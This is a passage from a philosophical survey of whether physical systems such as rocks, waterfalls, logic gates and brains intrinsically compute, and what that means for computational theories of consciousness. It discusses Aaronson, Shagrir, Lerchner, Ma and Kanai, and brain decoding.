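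Putnam's rock and Maudlin's machine therefore create a dilemma for computational theories of consciousness. If running a program depends only on the states a system actually goes through, far too many things run it. Adding a requirement about what the system would have done with other inputs means that an experience can depend on parts that do nothing while it lasts.

### How far the theorem reaches

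Putnam's proof is widely thought to have refuted the simple mapping account. If any set of total states counts as a state, and only the actual run matters, then a rock does implement every automaton without inputs. This doesn't show that it does so on every reasonable account of implementation. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, describes accounts that add a condition about causes, mechanisms or meaning. Each has a drawback. For instance, a condition about meaning excludes the rock if its states represent nothing, but then philosophers can no longer use computation to explain how brains come to represent things. Another proposal is to limit how much of the computation the mapping itself may do.

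*Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 book, which adds a condition about information. A system's physical states must carry the same information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map to, "neither more nor less". The strip of paper fails this condition. The computational state ODD specifies only that the number of 1s so far is odd, but a strip reading 1101 records every input and its place in the sequence. An electronic circuit that switches between two voltages could pass, because the voltage reveals only whether the count is odd or even. If the circuit also kept a log of its inputs, the part without the log would still pass, but no part of the strip carries only that one bit.

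Anderson and Piccinini reject both the claim that every physical system performs every computation and the weaker claim that every system performs at least one. According to Kersten, they show that an argument modelled on Chalmers's constructions meets their conditions on states and transitions but fails their condition on information. They add that ordinary computers are also useful to an agent, but that a system can compute without being useful. If they are right, computation is intrinsic to some systems and absent from others. They do not extend this to consciousness, which they think most likely also involves physical qualities that no computational description captures. Kersten finds their case for this hasty, and also wonders how their account fits the way neuroscientists build computational models.

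Curtis-Trudel argues that even if every system did perform every computation, claims about implementation need not be trivial. People who ask what a machine is computing have already chosen how to interpret its physical states, for example by treating high voltage as 1 and low voltage as 0. Given that choice, the claim that the machine is running a particular program is substantial and may well be false. This explains how engineers can test a chip without first refuting Putnam's argument. The point is less helpful to a computational theory of mind, because whether someone has a toothache should not depend on how anyone chooses to interpret their brain.

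## A waterfall that plays chess

Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did in its seven minutes, but a related argument uses a mapping that also covers what would have happened from other starting states. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the waterfall argument and cites versions by Putnam and Searle. Its supporters conclude that a computation has meaning only relative to an outside observer. Aaronson replies by asking how much of the computing that observer would have to do.

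### Any rule from the same water

Pick *n* possible states of a waterfall and call them *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The laws of physics turn each of them into a later state, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. If those laws are reversible, two different initial states never lead to the same final state. Now take any *permutation* σ of the numbers from 1 to *n*, meaning a rule that puts them in some order. Label each initial state *s*ᵢ with *i* and each final state *t*ᵢ with σ(*i*). Under these labels, the waterfall computes σ. With three states, it can compute either of these rules:

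| Initial state | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Final state | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | *t*₃ |
| Label, if the rule moves each number up one and sends 3 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Label, if the rule swaps 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The water behaves the same way in both cases. With enough states, the initial labels can stand for chess positions, and the final labels for the same positions together with a good move in each. (Many positions share a best move, so the final label has to include the position to keep the labels distinct.)

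If the position had been different, the water would have started in a different state and still ended in one labelled with a good move, so the labels meet a simple version of the counterfactual requirement. They fail Chalmers's stricter demand for separate parts, because they go from position to move in one step, with nothing in between matched to the parts of a chess program. But even that demand may be too weak. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), work by Sutter and colleagues amounts to a triviality argument that still works under conditions of this kind. The argument needs gerrymandered and very complex translations, which suggests limiting the kinds of translation allowed.

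### The price of the labels

There are six permutations of three numbers, so picking one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Picking an arbitrary permutation of 1,000 states takes

log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 bits.

Writing out all 1,000 answers at about 10 bits each would take about 10,000 bits, so the labels contain practically all of the answers. The waterfall contributes only the fact that different initial states have different final states. A row of 1,000 stationary pegs would work equally well if someone gave each peg one label for "before" and another for "after". With an ordinary chip, one short rule (high voltage is 1, low voltage is 0) covers every state, however many there are.

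Labels for chess do not have to be arbitrary, though. In 1982 David Horne wrote a 672-byte (5,376-bit) chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 home computer, although it left out castling and a few other rules. Someone labelling the waterfall could run a program like this on each position and use the move it chose as the label. A short rule would then replace the long list of labels and cover far more than 1,000 positions, but that rule would contain a chess program.

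### Asking the water for a move

To use a waterfall to choose chess moves, someone would need an efficient way to turn a position into an initial state of the water and an efficient way to read a good move from the final state. Computer scientists call this kind of translation from one problem to another a *reduction*. Aaronson thinks any reasonable reduction from chess to waterfalls would almost certainly solve the chess problem itself and make no essential use of the water.

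Let *A* be any chess program that can consult a waterfall repeatedly, using each result to set up the next run. He conjectures that there is always another program, *A*′, that plays equally well and needs similar amounts of time and memory, but never consults the waterfall. If so, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, and this does not depend on any observer.

If a chess computer takes the place of the waterfall, a program that consults it only has to pass on the position and copy out the reply. Without the chess computer, the program would have to search through the moves itself, which takes much longer. "Similar" therefore has to be defined fairly strictly. If *A*′ could take as much extra time as it needed to simulate whatever *A* consulted, it could do without the chess computer too, and the test would not distinguish a chess computer from a waterfall.

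### Reductions that do all the work

Complexity theorists, who study how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, had a similar difficulty defining the hardest problems in a class called *NP*. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as one can check a completed sudoku. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if polynomial-time programs that can consult a solver for it could solve every other problem in NP.

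Replacing NP with P in this definition would not identify the hardest problems in P. A polynomial-time program can solve any problem in P without consulting anything, so deciding whether a number is even would count as one of the hardest.

Theorists avoid this by weakening the translating program. They often limit its working memory to an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so the program has room for a few counters but not for a copy of its input. When Aaronson wrote, researchers strongly believed, but had not proved, that such programs cannot solve every problem in P. He applies the same lesson to philosophy, arguing that the claim that a chess computation is equivalent to a waterfall is empty unless a translator too weak to solve either problem by itself can show the equivalence.

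*Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which a counting machine simulates a universal computer, one that can run any program, under a decoder that does all the computing. The machine starts with a description of some state of the universal computer and adds a 1 to the end at each step. The decoder counts the 1s, runs the universal computer for that many steps from the described state, and outputs the result.

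Several earlier definitions of simulation allow this because they put no limit on the decoder. Cotler and Rezchikov limit the decoder's running time according to the length of its output, so the counting machine no longer qualifies as a simulation. If the universal computer reaches a state that never changes, the output stays the same length, but the decoder has to run for longer and longer to produce it.

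Their definition also lets them prove that some systems are not universal computers. They require a computation to tolerate small errors, so a region of physical states has to stand for each state of the computer. Consider a system that preserves volume in a space of limited size, such as the frictionless motion of particles in a box, described by their positions and momenta. To count without end, it would need a separate region for each number and would have to carry each region into the next. Because volume is preserved, the regions could never get smaller, so infinitely many would not fit. The result is about idealised systems, since a real laptop cannot count for ever either. But it applies to every decoder that tolerates small errors, however the observer chooses the regions.

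### Limiting the decoder's length

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a different limit in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019). He treats an interpretation of a physical system as two mappings. One pairs the system's states with states of an abstract machine, and the other pairs the machine's inputs with interventions on the system, such as pressing a key. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. If several interpretations pass this test, he considers the simplest one best, measuring simplicity by description length.

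In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse adds that implementation is then a matter of degree, and that we should judge an interpretation's length relative to the complexity of the machine. Otherwise the best interpretation of anything would be the shortest one, which maps all its states to the single state of a machine that does nothing. The chess labels for the waterfall are about as long as a description of the chess program, so they do badly by this measure. For a chess computer, the rules for reading voltages and memory locations can be much shorter than the program.

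David Joslin objected that ordinary computers need complicated mappings too, because they keep moving data between memory and disk. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. That seems right, because the computer keeps a record of where the data is, and a short rule can refer to it.

The two limits can give different results, because some decoders are long but fast and others are short but slow:

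| How the decoder finds the move | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| It reads high voltages as 1 and low voltages as 0 | Short | Short |
| It looks up the position in a table of all positions | Enormous | Short |
| It searches every possible continuation of the game | Short | Enormous |

By one estimate there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, so nobody could build the table, but a well-organised one would give an answer quickly. A limit on running time alone would therefore allow it. Aaronson's conjecture avoids this problem because it also covers memory. A program that searched every continuation to the end would play perfectly and could be quite short, so a limit on length alone would allow it, even though it would never finish in practice. Millhouse's comparison with the complexity of the machine helps here, because the search program is itself a full description of a machine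 that plays perfect chess.

### One game on one board

Aaronson offers no proof of his conjecture, and water can sometimes help with a computation. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka described a "liquid brain". According to *List of Physical Visualizations*, LEGO motors shook a tank of water in response to the input, and a camera passed images of the ripples to a perceptron, a very simple classifier. The combination distinguished the spoken words "zero" and "one" much more accurately than a perceptron alone. Because the perceptron was too weak to do this so well by itself, the water contributed to the computation by the standard that theorists use for P-completeness. The conjecture is about chess and natural waterfalls, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does mean that we have to consider each system and each task separately.

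A single game is harder to deal with, because the labels that make the waterfall play it are short and take almost no time to read. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so recording a move takes about 5 bits, and a game of 40 moves on each side takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Complexity classes do not help, because they describe how the time or memory needed grows over an infinite family of problems. Strictly speaking, even the whole of chess on an ordinary board is one finite table.

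In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess generalized to an *n* × *n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. A polynomial-time translator therefore could not play perfectly on its own as the board grows. However, the proof implies nothing about the standard 64-square board, because it concerns boards of increasing size.

Aaronson accepts that statements about growth need not imply anything about a particular size, and that much of complexity theory rests on unproved conjectures. But he points out that theorists can sometimes prove limits for particular sizes. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that a circuit able to decide the truth of every sentence of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language would need at least 10¹²⁵ gates. He also thinks that people who reject the conclusions of the best available theory should have to explain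 why, so a defender of the waterfall would need to describe an efficient translation or give some reason to expect one. This reply works well for chess but much less well for a toothache, which is a single event and not one case of a problem that can be made larger without limit.

### Reasonable encodings

Aaronson assumes that programs will describe the water's states in a "reasonable" way, and a critic might suspect that this assumes his conclusion. He raises this objection in a footnote and answers that every computational problem involves a commitment about how to write down the inputs and outputs. If people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but that would not matter to anyone who wanted to factor numbers written in the usual way. Similarly, if describing the waterfall's states meant solving chess problems, the task would no longer be only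 to simulate a waterfall. *Computation in Context* makes a related point with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. A pile of cards can be counted as 52 cards or one pack, but once we decide what to count, the number is not up to us.

This is enough for people who have already agreed on an encoding, but it does not explain what makes an encoding of water reasonable. Millhouse's criterion has a similar weakness, because description length depends partly on the programming language. For a small abstract machine, the choice of language might affect that length more than the choice between rival interpretations does.

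### Who is using the waterfall?

Aaronson talks of using a waterfall, but his argument does not need an actual user to interpret the waterfall. His conjecture is about which programs are possible, so it is true or false whether or not anyone runs them. By contrast, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) hold in *When does a physical system compute?* that there is no computation without encoding and decoding, so something must be using the computer, but they deny that this makes computation subjective.

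David Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues, much as Copeland did about Searle's wall, that the computing takes place when someone constructs the mapping. One reader replied that a brain can think before anyone has written down a mapping from its states to a computation, so nobody has to construct the mapping, and if a suitable one only has to exist, one exists for a rock too. This is a good objection to Manheim's version, but it does not affect Aaronson's or Millhouse's, because the rule for a mapping has the same length and takes the same time to apply whether or not anyone has written it down.

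Another reader thought "refuting" was too strong a word, because excluding some interpretations does not tell us which of the others is correct. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) show in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that a universal computer, which takes a program and data as input, can still be interpreted in infinitely many ways. If we treat the program as fixed and only the data as input, the same system counts as a machine for running that one program, and we can do this for any program. A laptop's designers decided in advance how to read its states, but nobody did so for a brain or an ant colony. Wolpert and Korbel leave open how to determine which of the possible computations such a system is really performing.

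## A logic gate that computes AND or OR

Computer chips consist largely of *logic gates*, small circuits whose output voltage depends on the voltages at their inputs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use one of the simplest gates to argue that the physics of a machine never settles what it computes, even when engineers built it for computing. The gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts:

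| First input | Second input | Output | Reading if 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | Reading if 0 V is 1 and 5 V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Engineers call the two conventions positive and negative logic, and they use both.

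None of the replies to the rock and waterfall arguments removes this ambiguity. Under either reading, the gate would give the right output for any inputs, so both readings meet the counterfactual requirement. Each input and output has its own wire, so both also meet Chalmers's stricter condition. Both rules fit on one line and take one voltage measurement to apply, so Millhouse's limit on the length of the mapping and Aaronson's concern with the work of decoding give no reason to prefer either one.

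The freedom to choose labels has limits, though. If we choose a convention separately for each of the three wires, there are eight possible labellings, and each gives a different function. None of these functions is *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Exclusive or gives 1 in two rows of its table and 0 in the other two, but under every labelling this gate has one output that differs from the other three.

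Some circuits compute the same function under both conventions. A *full adder* takes three binary digits and gives their total as a two-digit binary number. For 1, 1 and 0 it gives 10, which is two. Swapping every 0 and 1 makes the inputs 0, 0 and 1 and the output 01, which is again the right total. This always works, because the swap changes both the total of the inputs and the number in the output from *t* to 3 − *t*. Bishop and Nasuto accept that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but they insist that the choice of convention always helps to determine the function. The adder, however, computes the same function when the convention is swapped for every input and output.

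### A device with three voltage ranges

In the two-voltage gate, both readings sort the physical states into the same two groups and differ only in how they label them. In 2001 the philosopher Oron Shagrir described a device for which the groups differ too. Its wires can be low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (above 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

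| Inputs | Output | Reading if only high is 1 | Reading if only low is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device computes AND if we group middle with low, and OR if we group middle with high. When one input is middle and the other high, the inputs differ under the first grouping and match under the second. This is a worse problem for a computational theory of mind than a change of names, which would not affect whether the inputs match. If an experience depended on whether two signals in a brain matched, the theory would need a rule for which grouping counts.

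### Content, mechanism or common structure

Shagrir argues that a device may have several computational structures at once, and that what its states represent determines which one counts. Mark Sprevak argued in 2010 that the same applies to the two-voltage gate, since only what its voltages represent could determine whether it computes AND or OR. This view matches how neuroscientists talk when they describe a group of cells as computing the distance to an object.

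Besides giving up computational explanations of representation, this answer can leave the choice between AND and OR open even when content is settled. Suppose the gate is in a car, where 5 volts at an input means that a seat belt is fastened and 0 volts means that it is unfastened. The output keeps a warning light off at 5 volts and turns it on at 0. We can say that the gate checks whether both belts are fastened, which is AND, or whether at least one is unfastened, which is OR. The contents are the same either way. Shagrir and Sprevak could reply that the gate computes a function from seat belts to warnings, and that AND and OR are two notations for it. That seems right, but then we never needed content to choose between AND and OR for the two-voltage gate. Content is more useful for the three-range device, where we might use it to decide whether a middle voltage belongs with low or with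 high.

Gualtiero Piccinini answers that what a component computes depends on its function in the system that contains it. If the output of Shagrir's device runs a motor that starts only above 5 volts, the system responds to low and middle in the same way, so they count as the same value. If the motor started at 2.5 volts, middle and high would count as the same value instead. This grouping doesn't require anyone to interpret the voltages, just as a bacterium can add serine without anyone interpreting TCG.

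The weakness of this answer is that a system's behaviour can fix the groups without fixing which one is 0 and which is 1. Someone could swap 0 and 1 throughout the description of the machine, motor included, and the new description would be as accurate as the old one. A machine might also contain two motors that start at different voltages. Piccinini could say that the device then computes both functions, but he would have to give up the idea that it performs only one computation.

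Bishop and Nasuto make this objection to every account of this type. They grant that a mechanism's parts and causes limit which computational descriptions fit it well, and that natural selection narrows the choice further. But they think a description that fits well is still only a description, and that evolution selects mechanisms without attaching a particular computation to them. In one of their examples, the program that moves the pieces in a game of chess also controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. The example supports this conclusion about the program's purpose, but it is less convincing about the computation, since the program goes through the same steps in both settings.

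In 2018, Joe Dewhurst proposed instead that the gate computes only what the two readings have in common. On his view, AND and OR are two descriptions of a single computation, in which the output is at one particular voltage only when both inputs are. Dimitri Coelho Mollo objected that if the actual voltages identify the computation, a 3.3-volt chip and a 5-volt chip can never compute the same thing. We can avoid this by identifying the computation by the pattern of sameness and difference among the voltages rather than by their values.

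Shagrir's device is a harder case for Dewhurst. We have to keep all three ranges separate to preserve what its two readings share, and a device that responded to finer differences would need finer ranges. If every possible grouping counts as a reading, then all the readings share only the complete physical description, and describing the computation is the same as describing the physics. Dewhurst therefore seems to need Piccinini's answer as well as his own. Together they give a reasonable position, in which the mechanism determines which states are grouped together and people can name the groups as they like.

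### Syntax and physics

This ambiguity matters for minds because of an argument by John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass back good answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that rules for handling symbols, or *syntax*, are not enough for meaning. With his later example of the wall he went further, holding that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He also thought that scientists who call the brain a computer unknowingly rely on a *homunculus*, a little person in the head who reads the symbols.

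The gate supports part of this, since people decide which voltage to call 1. But once the chip exists, they do not decide which voltages it responds to in the same way. In TTL, for decades a standard family of 5-volt chips, a gate responds to any input above 2 volts as high and any input below 0.8 volts as low. Its output then falls well within one of those ranges, so small errors do not build up from gate to gate. Searle could say that this physical grouping is still not syntax, because nothing is a symbol, or a coin, unless someone uses it as one. He would then need a reason to think that a computational theory of mind requires symbols in that sense.

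### The mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, offers such a reason. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes his statement that the paper does not represent the company's views. Accounts of implementation map a machine's physical states to a program's abstract ones. Lerchner asks where the abstract states and the mapping come from, and argues as follows:

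1. At the scale of chips and cells, physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. A circuit may settle at stable levels, which Lerchner calls *discretization*, but this does not yet give a finite set of symbols.
2. To get symbols, someone has to treat a whole range of physical states as one item, such as "1". He calls this *alphabetization*.
3. The symbols stand for concepts, and only an agent with experiences can have concepts. The concept of red, for example, comes from what many experiences of red have in common.
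4. A physical process therefore counts as a computation only because of an experiencing agent, whom he calls the *mapmaker*.
5. Since computation presupposes consciousness, it cannot produce consciousness.

People who think the right program would be conscious assume that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. Lerchner argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, which gives rise to concepts, and that computation comes last.

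Lerchner illustrates the argument with a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to decode it, the series is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices, or noise. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings, so he concludes that the computation is not in the device.

The two-voltage gate would have been a better example for him. The Beethoven example covers only a single run, like Putnam's example of a rock over seven minutes, and leaves out what the device would do if someone changed one of the voltages. It also mainly concerns what the voltages are *about*. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a process is organised can agree that this organisation doesn't settle whether the process is about music or shares.

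The second step also looks weaker given how chips work. Lerchner says a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that disappears from the computation because the mapmaker has chosen to count both voltages as the same. In a TTL chip, however, the next gate also responds to both voltages in the same way. Lerchner would class that as discretization, but once the circuit has grouped the voltages, alphabetization adds only the names and what they stand for. A theory that ties pain to a pattern of causes does not need anyone to name the states.

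The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. If "computation" means handling symbols that stand for someone's concepts, and concepts require experience, then computation presupposes consciousness. A functionalist can stop using the word "computation" and say that consciousness depends on causal organisation. The LessWrong post *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner's treatment of concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition".

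Lerchner's second argument does not depend on the meaning of the word. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, and he thinks that a chip running a model of a brain likewise produces no experience. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. He argues that connecting the chip to cameras and robotic arms doesn't help, because its program still works only on numbers that engineers have defined. The glucose example works if consciousness is like a chemical product. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so we first need to know whether consciousness is more like glucose or more like addition.

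Even refuting functionalism completely would leave open whether computers can be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, separate objections to the claim that computational organisation determines consciousness from arguments that digital systems cannot be conscious. One can reject that claim and still allow that some digital machines are conscious because of their hardware. Lerchner accepts that a nonbiological system with the right physical dynamics might be conscious, but sees no reason to think that a silicon chip has those dynamics. That may be fair, but this judgement about chips does not follow from the ambiguity of symbols.

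### The mapmaker's own brain

One objection is that the mapmaker has a brain, and the voltages in a neuron are as continuous as those in a chip. If a brain can have concepts only when a mapmaker divides up its states, that mapmaker needs another mapmaker, and so on. Otherwise, some physical processes produce concepts without anyone interpreting them. The LessWrong post takes the second option. It treats the mapmaker as a further layer of processing in the brain, and adds that software could carry out the same processing.

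Lerchner replies to the first half of this in his paper. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a homunculus or a decoder somewhere in the brain. On his account, the organism's metabolism, rather than any choice it makes, filters a continuous environment into separate states, and the organism's experience comes with this filtering.

That stops the regress, but Lerchner now allows one kind of physical system to sort the world into discrete states without outside help, so he has to explain why a circuit's sorting is different. He discusses a related case, a computer program that finds clusters in data without being told what to look for. It might group images of red things together, for example. Lerchner calls the result a compressed address, and says it is not the concept of red because it is not based on any experience of red. This may be true, but it assumes that the program has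 no experiences, so it cannot be part of a proof that programs have none. The post makes the opposite assumption when it says that software could do any processing a brain does. If metabolism matters in the way Lerchner thinks, copying the processing would not be enough.

### What relabelling leaves unchanged

The fullest reply to Searle and Lerchner is Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). Ma and Kanai agree with them that labels are observer-relative and that no theory of consciousness should depend on labels. They deny that the same holds for a system's causal organisation, which is revealed by how the system responds to interventions. Whether a person calls a voltage 1 or 0 has no effect on whether the next gate switches.

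Ma and Kanai propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for mattering to consciousness. The first, C1, is that the property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing its dynamics, just as a triangle's angles stay the same whichever axis we call *x*. The second, C2, is that the system's variables must constrain one another, so that a change in one alters the future of the others, and that interventions on the variables must have the effects characteristic of that organisation. Ma and Kanai do not claim that a system which meets both criteria is conscious.

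A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets C1 and, because it responds reliably to changes of temperature, one part of C2. It fails the other part because it has only one variable in the paper's simple description. By the same reasoning, the AND/OR gate probably fails that part too, since its inputs affect its output but its output does not affect them. "Computes AND" fails C1 because it becomes "computes OR" when we swap the names. The pattern common to both readings does pass C1, and this is close to Dewhurst's answer.

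To locate the observer's contribution, Ma and Kanai distinguish three choices, which they call tiers:

| Tier | What has to be chosen | Example | Status, according to Ma and Kanai |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | Labels for the states | Calling 5 volts 1 or 0 | Arbitrary |
| ii | The system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions | Describing neurons by firing rate or by membrane voltage | Chosen by scientists, but open to test |
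| iii | The level of detail at which to specify the system's states | Counting states as the same if they lead to the same future behaviour | Fixed by the dynamics, once the tier ii choices and a criterion are in place |

Ma and Kanai's main argument is that researchers can be wrong in their choice of variables for a system but not in how they label it. If researchers divide a brain into the wrong parts, they will predict effects that do not appear when they stimulate those parts. The Beethoven example belongs to tier i because relabelling the voltages as stock prices doesn't change any prediction about the device's behaviour. Lerchner holds that picking out any physical state as a "readout" or "hidden state" is already alphabetization. Ma and Kanai think this conflates naming a state with identifying it by what it does.

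Ma and Kanai test the criteria on a *Hopfield network*, a set of connected nodes that settles into one of several stable patterns. A simple version has three nodes, each either + or −. The nodes update one at a time, and each takes the sign of the sum of the other two, or stays as it is if they cancel out. The stable patterns are +++ and −−−. If someone flips the first node of +++, the other two flip it back. If someone flips the first two nodes, the third flips too, and the network settles at −−−. Renaming the nodes does not affect any of this, so the network meets C1, and its nodes constrain one another as C2 requires. They add that nobody should consider such a network conscious, because it lacks other features that theories of consciousness require, such as a model of itself.

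Ma and Kanai compare the network with a *lookup table* that stores the final pattern for every starting pattern, which takes eight entries for three nodes. The table gives the same answers as the network, but changing one entry leaves the others as they were. In the network, if we reverse the link between the first two nodes, so that each pushes the other towards the opposite sign, four of the eight starting patterns (−++, +−+, +−− and −+−) stay as they are instead of settling at +++ or −−−. Ma and Kanai therefore say that the table lacks the network's organisation, although nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs.

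### Choosing the variables

A slightly different lookup table is harder to exclude. Suppose a machine keeps the current pattern in three memory cells and uses a table to find the next pattern, one step at a time. If someone flips a cell in +++, the table flips it back. As long as we intervene only on the three cells, the machine responds exactly like the network, and each cell affects the future of the others. The difference appears only when we include the table's entries among the variables. So whether this machine has the network's organisation depends on a choice that Ma and Kanai admit scientists have to make at tier ii.

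They would answer that scientists can test such choices, which is true in this case. Someone who opens the machine and changes an entry will find out that it is not a Hopfield network inside. But the test does not show whether the machine's internals matter for consciousness, or whether a description in terms of three cells is enough. Both descriptions correctly predict the variables they mention.

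Shagrir's device poses the same problem in a simpler form. The AND grouping and the OR grouping each predict every output correctly in their own terms, so experiments can't refute either. Ma and Kanai could appeal to a tier iii measure such as effective information, which is higher here when all three ranges are kept apart (about 0.99 bits) than under either two-way grouping (0.81 bits). This gives a definite result that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. But Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different measures can select different levels of detail in the same system, and that the choice of measure depends partly on what one thinks consciousness is.

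So an observer still has to choose the variables, the interventions and the measure, but has much less power than one who can read a wall as WordStar. Once these are chosen, the answer does not depend on anyone's wishes. That is enough objectivity for most of science. A theory of consciousness needs more, because a person is either in pain or not before any scientist chooses a measure. Ma and Kanai's position requires one choice of variables to be the right one for consciousness, and they do not claim to have a principle for identifying it.

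Bishop and Nasuto have two replies to Kanai's version of this view. The first is that even if each system's causal organisation is its own, "the right organisation" is an abstract type that many systems could share, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This argument would also apply to being alive, which is a type shared by whales and bacteria, yet whales are alive whether or not anyone decides that they are. Bishop and Nasuto need the same to be true of metabolism, which is also a type, because they think consciousness depends on it.

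Their second, more substantial reply is that two systems could have the same causal organisation even though only one has anything at stake in what happens to it. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, whereas engineers build and maintain a computer. In their view, only organisms that produce themselves in this way have states that matter to them, and consciousness depends on having such states. As evidence, they cite a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons through a grid of electrodes. The robot showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself, which they attribute to the neurons' isolation from a living body. This is weak evidence, because the culture was also tiny and disorganised compared with a rat's brain.

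The AND/OR gate does not support the metabolic theory over its rivals. One can relabel a brain as easily as a chip, by calling a firing neuron 0 and a silent one 1. Relabelling a person's neurons does not stop their toothache, so the fact that a system allows both labellings cannot show that it lacks experiences.

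## Reading a brain or a neural network

Neuroscientists often study what a brain region represents by training a computer program to read scans of it. The program has to work on scans it was not trained on, so it can fail, whereas someone labelling the states of a waterfall can choose labels that are bound to come out right. When the program succeeds, the scans must contain the information it extracts, but the brain may still not use that information. The same problem arises with artificial neural networks, although researchers can inspect and alter all of a network's internal states.

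### Decoding a brain scan

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain the usual method, *multivariate pattern analysis*, with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer in a scanner looks at stripes that tilt one way on some trials and another way on others.

1. The scanner records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels.
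2. The researchers pick a region, such as V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. If it contains 100 voxels, each trial gives a list of 100 numbers.
3. They train a *linear classifier* on some of the trials. It multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and names one tilt if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below.
4. They test the classifier on the remaining trials, then repeat the process with the trials divided differently. If it does better than chance, the two tilts produce different patterns of activity.

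Many researchers then conclude that the region represents the tilt. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the *decoder's dictum*. The argument for it is that neurons also combine their inputs in a roughly linear way, so the next brain area could probably extract whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between the two sets of scans, including differences that the brain does not use.

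How well a classifier decodes a feature from a brain area may not show how strongly the area's cells respond to that feature. Most cells in an area called V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in a 2009 study by Seymour and others, classifiers identified motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. In one part of the monkey brain, recordings from single neurons show that the cells strongly distinguish one face from another, but a classifier using brain scans could not tell the faces apart.

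Even a correct result can mislead researchers about the form in which the brain stores something. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered binary codes for numbers from their decimal features because the two systems correspond so regularly. A test for the digits 1 and 3 could therefore come out positive for a brain that stored thirteen as 1101.

In Grice's terms, successful decoding shows that activity in V1 naturally means that the stripes tilt a certain way, much as tree rings mean a certain age. Researchers can go further and check whether the information affects behaviour. In 2007 Williams and others scanned people who were judging shapes. The researchers could decode the type of shape from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, only when the answer was correct.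 This suggests that people rely on the information in the later area.

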